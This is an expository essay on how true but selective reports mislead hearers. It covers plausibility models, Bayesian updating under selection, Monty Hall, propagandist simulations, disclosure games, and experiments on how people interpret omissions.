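A plausibility model consists of a set of worlds and a ranking of them by plausibility, which may include ties. Unlike a model based on probabilities, it doesn't measure how much more plausible one world is than another. The hearer knows whatever is true in every world in the model, and believes whatever is true in all the worlds at the top of the ranking. When she learns for certain that P is true, she deletes the worlds where P is false and keeps the others in order. She then believes whatever is true in all the highest-ranked worlds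 that remain.

In the plausibility model, a hearer can change her mind without believing a contradiction. In *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026), Alice believes not-p and then hears Bob announce p. With the standard method of updating beliefs, she ends up believing both p and not-p, while in the plausibility model she switches to believing p.

She can also lose a true belief by learning a truth. Smets, in *Dynamic Epistemic and Doxastic Logics*, a set of slides based on lectures with Alexandru Baltag, gives the example of Professor Albert Winestein, who feels that he is a genius. He knows that he must be either a genius or drunk, and he doesn't feel drunk. He ranks the three possibilities like this, with the most plausible first:

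1. He is a sober genius.
2. He is drunk and not a genius.
3. He is drunk and a genius.

In fact he is both drunk and a genius, but at first he believes that he is sober and a genius. When a blood test shows that he is drunk, he deletes the first world, which leaves the second at the top. He now correctly believes that he is drunk, but he gives up his true belief that he is a genius and concludes that he is not one.

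Everything the professor knew beforehand was true, and so was the test result. If he had drawn only valid conclusions, he would have learned that he was drunk but nothing about whether he was a genius. His mistake comes from the ranking. Van Benthem and Smets describe a similar example, which they call "misleading with the truth", in which someone has a correct belief for a wrong reason. The professor correctly believed that he was a genius, but only because he thought he was sober.

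So far the hearer has been certain that the report is true. Baltag and Smets (2011), in *Keep Changing Your Beliefs, Aiming for the Truth*, compare three levels of trust, using a pollster called Charles. He thinks that Mary will most likely vote Democrat, and that if she doesn't, she probably won't vote at all. He ranks a Republican vote last, but that is how she will vote. Charles then hears, correctly, that she won't vote Democrat:

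- If he is certain that the source is right, he deletes the Democrat world. The order is now no vote, Republican.
- If he trusts the source strongly, he moves both of the other worlds above the Democrat one. The order is now no vote, Republican, Democrat.
- If he barely trusts the source, he moves only the more plausible of those two worlds to the top. The order is now no vote, Democrat, Republican.

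In all three cases, he wrongly concludes that Mary won't vote. The cases differ if he later learns for certain that she will. If he had been certain or had strongly trusted the source, he correctly expects her to vote Republican, but if he had barely trusted it, he goes back to thinking that she will vote Democrat.

### Beliefs that no truth can overturn

A safe belief is a belief that the hearer would keep whatever truth she learned. In their chapter of Bonanno, van der Hoek and Wooldridge's *Logic and the Foundations of Game and Decision Theory (LOFT 7)* (2008), Baltag and Smets define a belief in Q as safe if Q is true in the actual world and in every world that the hearer ranks as at least as plausible. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker had earlier proposed a similar notion as a definition of knowledge.

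To see why the definition works, suppose that Q is true in all these worlds and the hearer learns some truth P. The actual world stays in the model, because P is true in it. The highest-ranked worlds that remain are therefore at least as plausible as the actual one, so Q is true in all of them and she still believes it. Now suppose instead that Q is false in some world v that she finds at least as plausible as the actual one. If she learns only that the world is either the actual one or v, she has learned a truth, but v is now at the top of the ranking, so she no longer believes Q. (The proof assumes that P and Q are about plain facts and not about what the hearer believes.)

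The professor ranks the actual world last, so a belief of his is safe only if it is true in all three worlds. "I am a genius or drunk" passes this test, but "I am a genius" doesn't.

Baltag and Smets also give an example with a hidden coin. Alice believes that it lies heads up, and she is right. While she is out of the room, Bob breaks the rules and looks at the coin. When she returns, she ranks the possibilities like this:

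1. Heads, and Bob has not looked.
2. Tails, and Bob has not looked.
3. Heads, and Bob has looked.
4. Tails, and Bob has looked.

The third world is the actual one. Someone truthfully tells Alice that if the coin is heads up, Bob knows it. This rules out only the first world, so she concludes that the coin is tails up. If she had heard nothing, she would have kept her true belief. Adding a truth to a report can therefore make it more misleading. This cannot happen if the hearer starts with true beliefs and draws only valid conclusions.

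Alice can't protect herself by looking for unsafe beliefs, because in this model anyone who believes something also believes that the belief is safe. A modeller who knows which world is actual can find her unsafe beliefs.

Falsehoods can still overturn safe beliefs, as Baltag, Fiutek and Smets (2026) note in *Suspending Judgement*. Before Bob looked at the coin, Alice's belief in heads was safe, but she would have lost it if a trusted referee had told her it was tails. A speaker can overturn a safe belief only by inserting or replacing statements, because omitting statements from a true report won't overturn it.

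### Which hearer to choose

The choice greatly affects the verdict. Of the 243 possible reports on the car, 32 contain no falsehood. The table shows how many of these leave the buyer with a false belief, assuming she had no other beliefs about the five facts.

| How the buyer reasons | Misleading reports | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Valid conclusions from true beliefs | 0 | None |
| Valid conclusions, but she believes "if b then ¬d" | 16 | All that mention the cold start |
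| The default rule about cold starts | 8 | Those that mention the cold start and leave out the repairs |
| The closed-world assumption | 31 | All except the full record |

A plausibility model gives the same eight reports as the default rule if, among cars that start in the cold, the buyer ranks those with recent trouble below those without it.

To choose between these hearers, it helps to ask what the actual hearer would say if she learned the omitted fact. If she said, "I thought this one was fine, but I know there are exceptions," a default rule would describe her reasoning well. If she said, "I thought that couldn't happen," she probably believed a false conditional before she heard the seller's report, and he may have exploited it.

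The closed-world assumption suits reports that are supposed to be complete, such as timetables and customs declarations, or the part of a report that answers a specific question. Argumentation frameworks work best when people are exchanging reasons, and plausibility models when information arrives in stages or the hearer doesn't fully trust its source. None of these models helps much when a report only makes the hearer somewhat more confident of something false, because modelling that requires probabilities.

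If a model assumes that every hearer starts with true beliefs and draws only valid conclusions, no half-truth can deceive a hearer in it. The closed-world assumption, that anything not stated or implied is false, has the opposite problem in ordinary conversation. It would count a car seller as misleading the buyer about a timing belt that neither of them had mentioned.

Default rules are easier to abuse, because a modeller can make almost any report misleading by inventing a rule that derives a falsehood from it. We should choose the rules in advance, as with the questions that define the record, and check that the intended audience reasons that way. For the car, we could show the seller's answer to buyers who know nothing about the repairs and ask what they conclude about the engine's past condition.

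Overestimating the hearer's trust can make a correction look more effective than it is. Suppose the seller later admits to the repairs, and the buyer believes him only weakly. If she then learns something that conflicts with her new beliefs about the car, she may go back to thinking that the engine never had any trouble.

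## Hearers who reason with probabilities

The car seller's answer may make the buyer only a little more confident that the engine has been fine. To model this, we give each possible world a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. The probability of a proposition H, written P(H), is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds where H is true.

When a Bayesian hearer learns that E is true, she gives probability zero to the worlds where E is false and scales up the others until they add up to 1 again. Statisticians call this conditioning on E. Her new probability for H is

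P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

Suppose the buyer thinks that 30% of cars like this one have had engine trouble in the past month, and that 60% of those would have driven well in yesterday's cold, compared with 90% of the rest. Out of 100 such cars, 18 with recent trouble and 63 without would have driven well. When the seller tells her about the cold start, her probability that there has been no trouble therefore rises from 0.70 to 63/81, or about 0.78. If the seller had mentioned the repairs, it would have fallen to zero. A buyer with a default rule would have concluded from the cold start that there had been no trouble, rather than just becoming more confident of it.

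### How far one truth can mislead

Eight points is a modest effect, but a single true statement can do much more. Let w be the actual world and H a hypothesis that is false in it. The statement "H or w" means that either H is true or the world is exactly as w describes. It is true because of its second half. H and w can't both hold, so the probability of the statement is P(H) + P(w), and a hearer who conditions on it ends up with

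P(H | H or w) = P(H) / (P(H) + P(w))

If she started with 0.2 for H and 0.01 for w, she now gives H a probability of 0.2/0.21, or about 0.95.

No other true statement can make H more probable. Any true statement E does not rule out w, so P(E) is at least P(H and E) + P(w). P(H | E) is therefore at most P(H and E) / (P(H and E) + P(w)). This bound is largest when E rules out none of the worlds where H is true.

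The statement is very artificial. If the buyer thinks each of the five facts about the car is as likely as not, the seller can raise her probability of no recent trouble from 0.5 to 16/17, or about 0.94, but only by telling her that either the engine has had no trouble in the past month, or else all of these are true: he is the first owner, the car drove well yesterday, it has a new timing belt, engine trouble put it in the shop, and the front tyres are worn. Any buyer would wonder why he mentioned the second possibility.

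A speaker can get the same effect with ordinary sentences by ruling out everything except H and w. Suppose the cook, acting alone, committed a murder in a large country house. The detective gives the butler a probability of 0.2 and the cook 0.01, and spreads the rest over the other guests and staff. A witness who gives true and relevant alibis for everyone except the butler and the cook raises the butler's probability to 0.95.

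So even if every statement in a report is true, the hearer can become almost certain of something false. The less probable she found the actual world, the closer to certainty she can get, and a more detailed description of the world is less probable. With ten even-odds facts about the car instead of five, the limit on her confidence rises from 0.94 to 0.998.

She can't reach certainty, though. The alibis also raise the cook's probability, from 0.01 to about 0.05, and a true statement never lowers the probability of the actual world. If the hearer initially gave that world some probability, she can always recover by learning the rest of the record. But if she conditions on a false statement, the actual world's probability drops to zero, and later scaling can't raise it.

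### Showing only the heads

Speakers more often mislead by choosing which evidence to show. Suppose a hearer starts out thinking that a coin is equally likely to be fair or to be biased so that it lands heads 80% of the time. The coin is in fact fair. The speaker tosses it 20 times, gets 10 heads and 10 tails, and shows the hearer only the 10 heads.

A biased coin is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as likely to produce a head as a fair one, so each head multiplies the odds in favour of bias by 1.6. Each tail multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. A naive hearer, who ignores how the speaker selected the tosses, starts with even odds and after ten heads reaches about 110 to 1, a probability of 0.99. If she had seen all 20 tosses, her probability would have been 0.01.

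The speaker could also have invented some tosses:

| What the speaker does | What the hearer learns | Her probability of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Reports everything | 10 heads, 10 tails | 0.01 |
| Omits the tails | 10 heads | 0.99 |
| Inserts ten false heads | 20 heads, 10 tails | 0.56 |
| Substitutes heads for the tails | 20 heads | 0.9999 |

Here the omission, which involves no falsehood, works far better than the insertion. Hiding a tail improves the odds by a factor of 2.5, while inventing a head improves them by only 1.6, so the speaker would have to invent twenty heads to match the effect of leaving out ten tails. The substitution adds very little to the effect of the omission. This ranking depends on what the speaker wants. If he wanted a biased coin to look fair, inventing a tail would help him more than hiding a head.

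A selection-aware hearer knows that the speaker tossed the coin 20 times and picked out the ten tosses that best suggest bias. From the ten heads, she learns only that at least ten of the twenty tosses came up heads. This happens with a biased coin 99.9% of the time and with a fair one 58.8% of the time, so her probability of bias is 0.999/(0.999 + 0.588), or about 0.63.

She is further from the truth than before she heard anything, although she has reasoned perfectly. Among thousands of hearers like her, half of them with fair coins, about 79% see ten heads, and 63% of that group have biased coins. The others see at least one tail among the ten best tosses, so they can work out exactly how many heads there were, and they become almost certain that the coin is fair. The average probability of bias that the hearers assign is 0.5, which matches the proportion of biased coins. For naive hearers,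 it would be about 0.95. Allowing for selection therefore removes the error on average, but not in every case.

How much the hearer should allow for omitted tosses also depends on how many tosses the speaker had to choose from. If there were only ten, the speaker has left nothing out and 0.99 is correct. If there were 200, either coin would almost certainly have produced ten heads, so the hearer's probability should stay at 0.5.

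### When ignoring selection is harmless

If the speaker had decided in advance to show the first ten tosses, whatever they were, the hearer could have taken them at face value. Grünwald and Halpern (2003), in *Updating Probabilities*, examine when a hearer can take a report at face value. They contrast a "naive space", which contains only the ways the world could be, with a "sophisticated space", which also covers what the speaker would say in each case. A hearer who conditions in the sophisticated space gets the right answer, provided she has the right probabilities. If she conditions in the naive space, she gets the same answer only when the speaker was equally likely to give this report in every world consistent with it. Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random.

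The condition fails in the Monty Hall problem. A game show has three doors, with a car behind one and goats behind the other two. A contestant picks door 1. The host, Monty Hall, knows where the car is, and opens door 3 to reveal a goat. Conditioning on "the car is not behind door 3" makes the car equally likely to be behind door 1 or door 2, so the contestant seems to have no reason to switch to door 2.

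But Monty's chance of opening door 3 depends on where the car is. If it is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he can open door 2 or door 3, and he opens door 3 with probability q. The probability that the car is behind door 1 is then q/(1 + q). If he chooses at random, q is 1/2, so this probability is 1/3 and the contestant should switch to door 2.

The naive answer of 1/2 is right only if q is 1, so that Monty opens door 3 whenever he can. But then he opens door 2 only when the car is behind door 3, so a contestant who sees him open door 2 should be certain where the car is. No value of q makes the naive answer right whichever door he opens. It would be right if Monty had forgotten where the car was, opened one of the other two doors at random and happened to find a goat. The contestant sees the same goat in both versions, so the answers differ only because Monty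 chose the door differently.

A contestant who doesn't know q still knows that door 1's probability is between 0 and 1/2, so switching never lowers the chance of winning. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2007) notes that always switching is the minimax-optimal strategy, which means it does best in the worst case. *Updating with incomplete observations* (De Cooman, 2014) proposes a general rule for hearers who know little or nothing about how the speaker selects. The rule gives lower limits on probabilities instead of exact values, so it sometimes leaves a decision open.

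Coarsening at random is hard to satisfy when the possible reports overlap. In an example from *Robust Probability Updating* (2015), someone rolls a die and reveals either that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}. After a 1, they can only name the first set, so the condition requires them always to name it after a 3 as well. After a 5, they can only name the second set, so they would also always have to name that one after a 3, and they can't do both. The condition does hold if the two reports are "odd" and "even", because then the speaker never has a choice.

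Someone who can leave things out nearly always has a choice of what to report. The car seller, for example, could have given any of 32 reports without saying anything false. The condition is therefore likely to fail in the cases where we most want to know whether a report misleads. Grünwald and Halpern conclude that the condition holds rather infrequently.

In the car sale, the buyer should ask how often sellers give this kind of answer. Suppose that half the sellers whose cars drove well but had recent trouble would mention only the cold start when asked about the engine. Of those without recent trouble, only one in ten would do so, because the rest would simply say that there had been none. Out of the 18 and 63 cars from before, that leaves 9 with recent trouble and 6.3 without. The seller's remark raises a naive buyer's probability of a trouble-free month from 0.70 to 0.78, but lowers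 a selection-aware buyer's to 0.41. (Sellers who expect buyers to reason like this may change what they say, and game theorists look for an equilibrium between the two.)

These frequencies are hard to know. Grünwald and Halpern point out that a hearer may not even know what the speaker could have said. In one of their examples, a lost soldier called Judy radios her headquarters, which replies that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in a particular part of it. Before the call, she could hardly have listed every reply she might get, let alone worked out how likely each one was for each place she might be.

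### Filtering and merging

Davis's *Algorithms of Deception!* strips the speaker and hearer down to short computer programs. A random process produces the numbers 1 to 4 with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 3/16 and 1/16. A program called Reporter receives 100,000 of these numbers and passes on a report. Another program, Audience, estimates the four probabilities, essentially by counting how often each number appears in the report. Davis tries four versions of Reporter:

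| What Reporter does | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on every number | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.187 | 0.062 |
| Reports a 4 every time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Passes on every 4, but only a fifth of the other numbers | 0.397 | 0.203 | 0.149 | 0.252 |
| Reports every 1 and every 4 as "1 or 4" | 0.281 | 0.248 | 0.190 | 0.281 |

The estimates in the first row are almost exactly right. The program in the second row replaces about 94% of the numbers with false ones. The last two programs report nothing false, yet Audience thinks that 4s are at least four times as common as they are. In Davis's story, Audience is a person whose life's work depends on the supply of 4s, and each Reporter sells a good that she needs in proportion to how common 4s are. The Reporter who filters protests that every outcome he reported was real. The Reporter who merges says that he reported everything he saw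 and that he may define his words as he likes.

A commenter on the post objected that merging categories is not a different method from selective reporting, since both pass on only part of the evidence. That is true, but selective reporting is easier for a hearer to undo. If Audience knew about the filter, it could multiply the counts of 1s, 2s and 3s by five and recover the right probabilities. If it knew about the merger, it could infer only that 1s and 4s together make up about 56% of the numbers, not how many were 4s.

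Merging also shows that a hearer can be misled even when coarsening at random holds. It holds here because the reports "1 or 4", "2" and "3" don't overlap. A hearer who already knew that 1s are eight times as common as 4s could condition on "1 or 4" and get the right answer. Audience gets the wrong answer because it has no information about the proportions and splits each "1 or 4" evenly between 1 and 4.

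Davis suggests treating deception as communication that systematically makes a listener's predictions worse, when the same way of reasoning would have worked well with direct observations or honest reports. This definition doesn't require intention, so it applies to an eight-line program.

### What people assume about the speaker

Experiments can test whether real hearers are naive or selection-aware. Ransom (2019), in *What Lies Behind the Data?*, reports a study, "Where the truth lies", run with Wouter Voorspoels, Danielle Navarro and Amy Perfors. It uses a game with four treasure maps, each with a shaded area that supposedly marks where treasure is buried. Only one map is genuine. A sender who knows which one it is reveals a few places where there really is treasure, and a receiver then picks a map. Senders can't lie, but they can choose which places to reveal.

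Imagine just two maps, one that shades four squares and another that shades the same four and four more. The larger one is genuine, but the sender reveals three places that all lie in the shared area. Both maps fit these clues. What the receiver should conclude depends on her sampling assumption, which is her assumption about how the sender picked them:

- Under weak sampling, she uses the clues only to rule out maps. They rule out neither, so she stays at even odds.
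- Under strong sampling, she assumes that the sender picked places at random from the genuine map. With the larger map, three random picks would all land in the shared area only one time in eight. She therefore favours the smaller map by 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89.

The sender can exploit a receiver who makes the strong assumption, without revealing anything false.

In the first experiment, 98 adults played the receiver. Each saw six sets of maps with three kinds of clues. Helpful clues fitted only the genuine map, uninformative clues fitted all four maps, and misleading clues fitted the genuine map but closely resembled a false one, the lure. The participants went through all the sets twice, once believing the clues came from a teammate and once believing they came from an opponent. With misleading clues, their rate of choosing the lure relative to the genuine map was a fifth as high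 when they thought they were facing an opponent. With uninformative clues, it was a third as high, even though those clues ruled out nothing.

Ransom compared the choices with several models. Strong sampling gave the best overall fit when people trusted the sender, with an average error of 0.09 against 0.14 for weak sampling. When they distrusted the sender, weak sampling fitted best, with 0.07 against 0.15. The clues were identical, so the difference must have come from what people thought about the sender. Some people were wary even of a supposed teammate, and more than a quarter of the responses to misleading clues in that condition were for a map other than the lure.

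In a second experiment, people played the sender and had to hide the genuine map by choosing one of the three kinds of clues. The analysis covers 76 participants. Their odds of choosing misleading clues over uninformative ones were three times as high when the receiver expected help from a teammate. Even then, most preferred to be uninformative. This was probably a mistake, because receivers in the first experiment did worst when they trusted the sender and got misleading clues. The models don't explain the senders' behaviour well either. They predict that uninformative clues always hide the truth best, so they can't account for the effect of trust.

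Senders respond to the receiver's trust only if they notice it. *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying* (Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier version of the experiment in which 120 students were told how many of a crew of six were deceivers and had to work out for themselves how suspicious the receiver would be. The number of deceivers made no detectable difference to their choices. They misled less when the misleading clues ruled out more of the false maps and so gave more away.

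People seem more inclined to mislead in ordinary situations. The same paper reports a survey of 96 psychology students, who chose answers in seven situations where the truth was awkward. In one, a man with a history of gambling problems comes home from Las Vegas, having won $2,000 at poker but lost $4,500 at other games, and his wife asks whether he gambled. The students chose a misleading answer, such as "I won $2000 playing Poker", 37% of the time. They told the full truth equally often, said something uninformative 15% of the time and lied 10% of the time. Ransom and his co-authors suggest that uninformative answers are less attractive in conversation because they arouse suspicion. For example, if the husband changed the subject to dinner, his wife would probably guess that he had lost money.

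Receivers in the treasure-map experiments were told whom they were dealing with. *Inferring the truth from deception* (Alister, Ransom and Perfors, 2023) tested whether people could work this out from the clues they received. Participants guessed the position and size of a hidden rectangle on a grid, using up to four points that an information provider had truthfully marked as inside or outside it. The provider could be helpful, random, uninformative or misleading. Some participants read a description of the provider's aims, and others had only the clues.

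In the first experiment, with 798 participants, 83% of those who had read about a misleading provider later identified it as unhelpful, compared with 5% of those given no description. Even participants who knew the provider was misleading tended to draw tight rectangles around the inside points, as if it had been trying to help. The second experiment, with 804 new participants, revealed the true rectangle after every other round. People with unhelpful providers now drew larger rectangles, but they behaved as though the points were random rather than chosen to mislead. Only 3% spotted a misleading provider from the clues alone.

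Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026) reach a similar conclusion from further experiments in *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*. People assume that a provider is trying to help unless they get explicit feedback, and even then they adjust less than a Bayesian would. Warning hearers about a selective speaker therefore doesn't make them fully selection-aware, and most will probably end up between the 0.99 and the 0.63 of the coin example.

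### A propagandist who shares only genuine results

Selection can also mislead people who have other sources of information. In 1954, the US tobacco industry's research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised research favouring its position. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, built a computer model to test whether selectively sharing other people's genuine results could be enough to mislead the public.

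In the model, action A succeeds half the time. Action B is slightly better, but nobody knows this at first. Think of an established treatment and a new one. Each round of the simulation goes like this:

1. Each scientist who currently thinks B is better tries it n times. The others use A, which teaches them nothing new.
2. The scientists share their results with their neighbours in a network, and everyone updates by Bayes' rule.
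3. Policy makers, who start out sceptical of B, update on the results of the k scientists they listen to.
4. A propagandist looks through all the scientists' results and passes on to the policy makers only those that happen to favour A.

The propagandist invents nothing and does not influence the scientists. Weatherall and colleagues ran each combination of settings 1,000 times and looked at what the policy makers believed once every scientist was more than 99% sure of B. They left out the runs where the scientists got it wrong, which were at most 10% of runs. The policy makers' beliefs were usually accurate without the propagandist, but under a wide range of settings the propagandist made them nearly certain that A was better.

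The propagandist chooses from studies that favour A by chance. If B succeeds 55% of the time, a study with ten trials has about a 26% chance of finding fewer than five successes, so if 20 scientists are testing B, about five studies per round will favour A. The chance that B succeeds in fewer than half the trials falls to about 13% with 100 trials per study, and to below 0.1% with 1,000. Larger studies therefore protected the policy makers in the simulations, as did a bigger difference between A and B, and listening to a larger share of the scientists. But adding scientists while each policy maker still listened to the same number often made things worse, because the propagandist had more chance results to choose from.

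On average, the scientists' results multiply a policy maker's confidence in B by a factor greater than 1 in each round of the model, and the propagandist's selection multiplies it by a factor less than 1. If the product of these factors is below 1, confidence keeps falling as long as the scientists debate. Earlier work on such networks found that slow debate can help scientists avoid settling on the wrong answer too soon, but in this model it can harm the public by giving the propagandist more time to lower policy makers' confidence.

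The policy makers may hear about the same study twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues prevented this double counting, the propagandist became weaker, especially against policy makers who listened to many scientists, but the overall pattern was similar.

The paper describes the policy makers as updating rationally on all their evidence. This is true only in the naive space, since they treat the propagandist's results as if nobody had selected them. If they knew how many studies the scientists had run, and that the propagandist passed on every result that favoured A, they could work out how many had favoured B. The simulations show how far selective sharing can mislead people who don't make this correction, but not how much of the public's confusion about smoking came from it rather than from, say, the industry's political donations.

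In another version of the model, the propagandist runs his own studies and publishes only those that favour A. He does best by making each study as small as possible. With resources for 1,000 trials of B, he could run 1,000 studies of one trial each and publish only the 450 or so failures, so that B appears never to work. If he ran a single study with all 1,000 trials, he would almost certainly have nothing to publish.

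Weatherall and colleagues also replaced the propagandist with a journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one result for each side in every round, even if that means repeating an old one. The policy makers get all their information from the journalist, so they hear equally often from both sides however lopsided the evidence is. The effect on their beliefs can resemble that of propaganda, even though the journalist doesn't intend to mislead them.

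## Hearers who expect things to be left out

Sellers may change their answers when they expect buyers to allow for selection. If mentioning only the cold start makes buyers suspicious, a seller whose engine has been fine has a good reason to say so outright. In an equilibrium, neither side has a reason to change its strategy. The standard model of such situations is the disclosure game, which the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each described in 1981. A simple version has these rules:

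- The seller knows the quality of his product. The buyer knows only how likely each quality is.
- The seller can prove the quality at no cost, or stay silent. He can't state a falsehood.
- The buyer pays the average quality she expects, given what the seller has or hasn't told her.
- The seller wants the highest price he can get, and both of them know all these rules.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, justifies the ban on falsehoods by pointing to product demonstrations and truth-in-advertising laws. In Sobel's version, from *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019), the seller can make a false claim, but the penalty is so large that he never does.

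### How silence unravels

Suppose the quality is 1, 2, 3 or 4, each equally likely. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay 2.5. A seller with quality 4 would do better by disclosing it, so he does. Buyers then know that a silent seller has quality 1, 2 or 3, and they pay only 2 for silence. Now the seller with quality 3 wants to disclose, and so on:

| Qualities that stay silent | What buyers pay for silence | What the best silent seller would gain by disclosing |
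|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Economists call this unravelling. It ends when only the worst seller is silent. Buyers then know that silence means quality 1, so his omission deceives nobody.

Milgrom's proof, which he credits largely to Grossman, covers all the qualities at once. A seller never has to accept less than disclosure would bring him, so the buyer's estimate is never below the true quality. But a buyer who reasons correctly is right on average, and estimates that are never too low can be right on average only if they are never too high.

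In Milgrom's version, the seller can also make vague statements, as long as they are true. The buyer always assumes the lowest quality his statement allows. If he says the quality is "at least 2", she concludes that it is exactly 2, because a seller with quality 3 would have said "at least 3".

If the seller doesn't mention repairs, a buyer who makes the closed-world assumption concludes that there were none, while the sceptical buyer concludes that there were some. The selection-aware buyer who heard only about the cold start still thought the engine might have been fine. If sellers of trouble-free cars could prove it, they would all do so in equilibrium, and her probability of a trouble-free month would fall to zero.

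In another possible outcome, the buyer ignores everything the seller says, so he tells her nothing useful. Milgrom rules this out by requiring the buyer to act in her own interest after any report. If the seller proves that the quality is 4, the buyer can't go on paying 2.5.

### When the speaker may have nothing to disclose

Milgrom points out that he has in effect assumed the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Ronald Dye dropped this assumption in 1985. As *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises his result, a buyer who doesn't know whether the seller has any information can't tell whether a silent seller is withholding information or has none, so unravelling is incomplete.

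Suppose that half the sellers have no evidence about their product's quality and so have to stay silent. Imagine 800 sellers, 200 of each quality. Of the 400 with evidence, those with quality 3 or 4 disclose it, and those with quality 1 or 2 stay silent. The silent group then consists of:

- 400 sellers without evidence, whose average quality is 2.5
- 100 sellers who are hiding quality 1
- 100 sellers who are hiding quality 2

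The average quality in this group is (1,000 + 100 + 200)/600, or about 2.17, so that is what buyers pay a seller who stays silent. This is an equilibrium because no seller would do better by switching. Sellers who can prove quality 1 or 2 would get a price of only 1 or 2 by disclosing it, so they prefer to stay silent. Sellers who can prove quality 3 or 4 would get less by staying silent, and sellers without evidence have no choice.

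No other dividing line works. If only sellers with quality 1 stayed silent, silence would be worth 2.2, and sellers with quality 2 would stay silent too. If sellers with qualities 1, 2 and 3 all stayed silent, silence would be worth about 2.29, and sellers with quality 3 would rather disclose.

Omission can now mislead even a buyer who reasons perfectly and knows all the rules. When a seller hides quality 1, the buyer overestimates it by 1.17 and thinks there is a one in three chance that the quality is 3 or 4, which she would have ruled out if he had disclosed it. Her estimates are still right on average, because she underestimates the good products whose sellers have no evidence.

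The less often sellers have evidence, the more a bad seller gains from silence:

| Chance that the seller has evidence | Qualities that sellers hide | What buyers pay for silence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.46 |
| 50% | 1 and 2 | 2.17 |
| 10% | 1 and 2 | 2.45 |

The dealer who has owned the car for two days is a seller without evidence. An owner who knows about the repairs can pass for such a seller by keeping quiet about the engine's history. This works only if ignorance is hard to prove. If the dealer could show when he bought the car, he would, because buyers would pay 2.5 for a product whose seller knows nothing and only 2.17 for one whose seller stays silent. Once all the ignorant sellers had done this, only those with something to hide would still be silent, and silence would unravel again.

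### Costly proof and other motives

Unravelling can also fail if proof costs money. Suppose every seller has evidence again, but disclosing it costs 1.2. A seller with quality 2 would be left with 0.8, which is less than buyers would pay even if they assumed the worst, so he stays silent. Unravelling can still happen if the cost is smaller. In *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), unravelling fails only if disclosure would leave some sellers worse off than revealing the worst possible information for free.

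But a small cost can make other outcomes possible too. If disclosure costs 0.6 and buyers take silence to mean quality 1, a seller with quality 2 discloses and keeps 1.4. If they take silence to mean quality 1 or 2, they pay a silent seller 1.5, so he stays silent. Each belief is correct when buyers hold it, so a buyer can't tell from the rules of the game alone how to interpret silence.

The argument also assumes that good sellers want buyers to know how good they are. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) gives a case where the informed person may want to hide what she knows. A buyer can reveal how much she values a product before the seller makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, but if she proves that she values it highly, he can charge her more. The paper finds that games of this wider kind can end in full, partial or no disclosure.

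### What people make of silence

Unravelling is complete only if hearers treat silence with what Montero and Sheth (2019), in *Naivety about hidden information*, call extreme scepticism. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether hearers do this. In their laboratory game, a sender chose whether to disclose private information, and a receiver then acted. They also asked senders to predict what receivers would do, and asked receivers about their own beliefs.

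Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld.

Naive receivers encourage withholding, as an example with the four qualities shows. If every seller has evidence, but 70% of buyers ignore silence and pay 2.5 while the rest correctly infer that silent sellers have quality 1 or 2 and pay 1.5, a silent seller gets 2.2 on average. A seller with quality 2 therefore gains by staying silent. The naive buyers here overestimate silent sellers by one point on average, unlike buyers in Dye's model, who are right on average.

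Later experiments have also found receivers too optimistic. The largest described here is Farina, Fréchette and colleagues' *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (2026), with 414 students at Columbia and New York University. It builds on another of Milgrom's models, in which the seller has N pieces of evidence but the buyer can take in only some of them. In one equilibrium of that model, the seller shows his best evidence, and the buyer assumes the rest is no better than the worst piece she has seen.

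Each round of the experiment went like this:

1. The computer chose a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. Both contained balls marked A, B, C or D. In the red urn, 45% of the balls were As and 10% were Ds, and in the yellow urn it was the other way round.
2. The sender saw the colour of the urn and N balls drawn from it.
3. The sender showed the receiver up to K of these balls, and could not misreport them.
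4. The receiver stated how likely the urn was to be red, from 0 to 100%. Receivers earned more on average for accurate answers, while senders earned more for higher ones.

Everyone knew N and K, played 30 rounds and saw the full result after each one. Farina and colleagues analysed the last 15 rounds, when the players had had time to learn. The table compares receivers' answers with the best answers they could have given in view of how senders actually behaved:

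| Balls drawn (N) | Balls the sender may show (K) | Average overestimate when the sender showed nothing | Average overestimate when the sender showed K balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9.9 points | 5.0 points |
| 3 | 3 | 14.6 points | −3.3 points |
| 10 | 1 | Too rare to measure | 11.6 points |
| 50 | 1 | Too rare to measure | 10.1 points |
| 10 | 3 | Too rare to measure | 4.7 points |
| 50 | 3 | Too rare to measure | 11.3 points |

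(The −3.3 and the 4.7 are not statistically distinguishable from zero.)

When senders had only one ball, they showed it 66% of the time. In equilibrium, they would hide only Ds and so show the ball at least 78% of the time. When they had 10 or 50 balls to choose from, they almost always showed as many as they could, but picked good ones. Receivers misjudged silence and selected evidence by similar amounts, but selection did more harm overall because it happened far more often.

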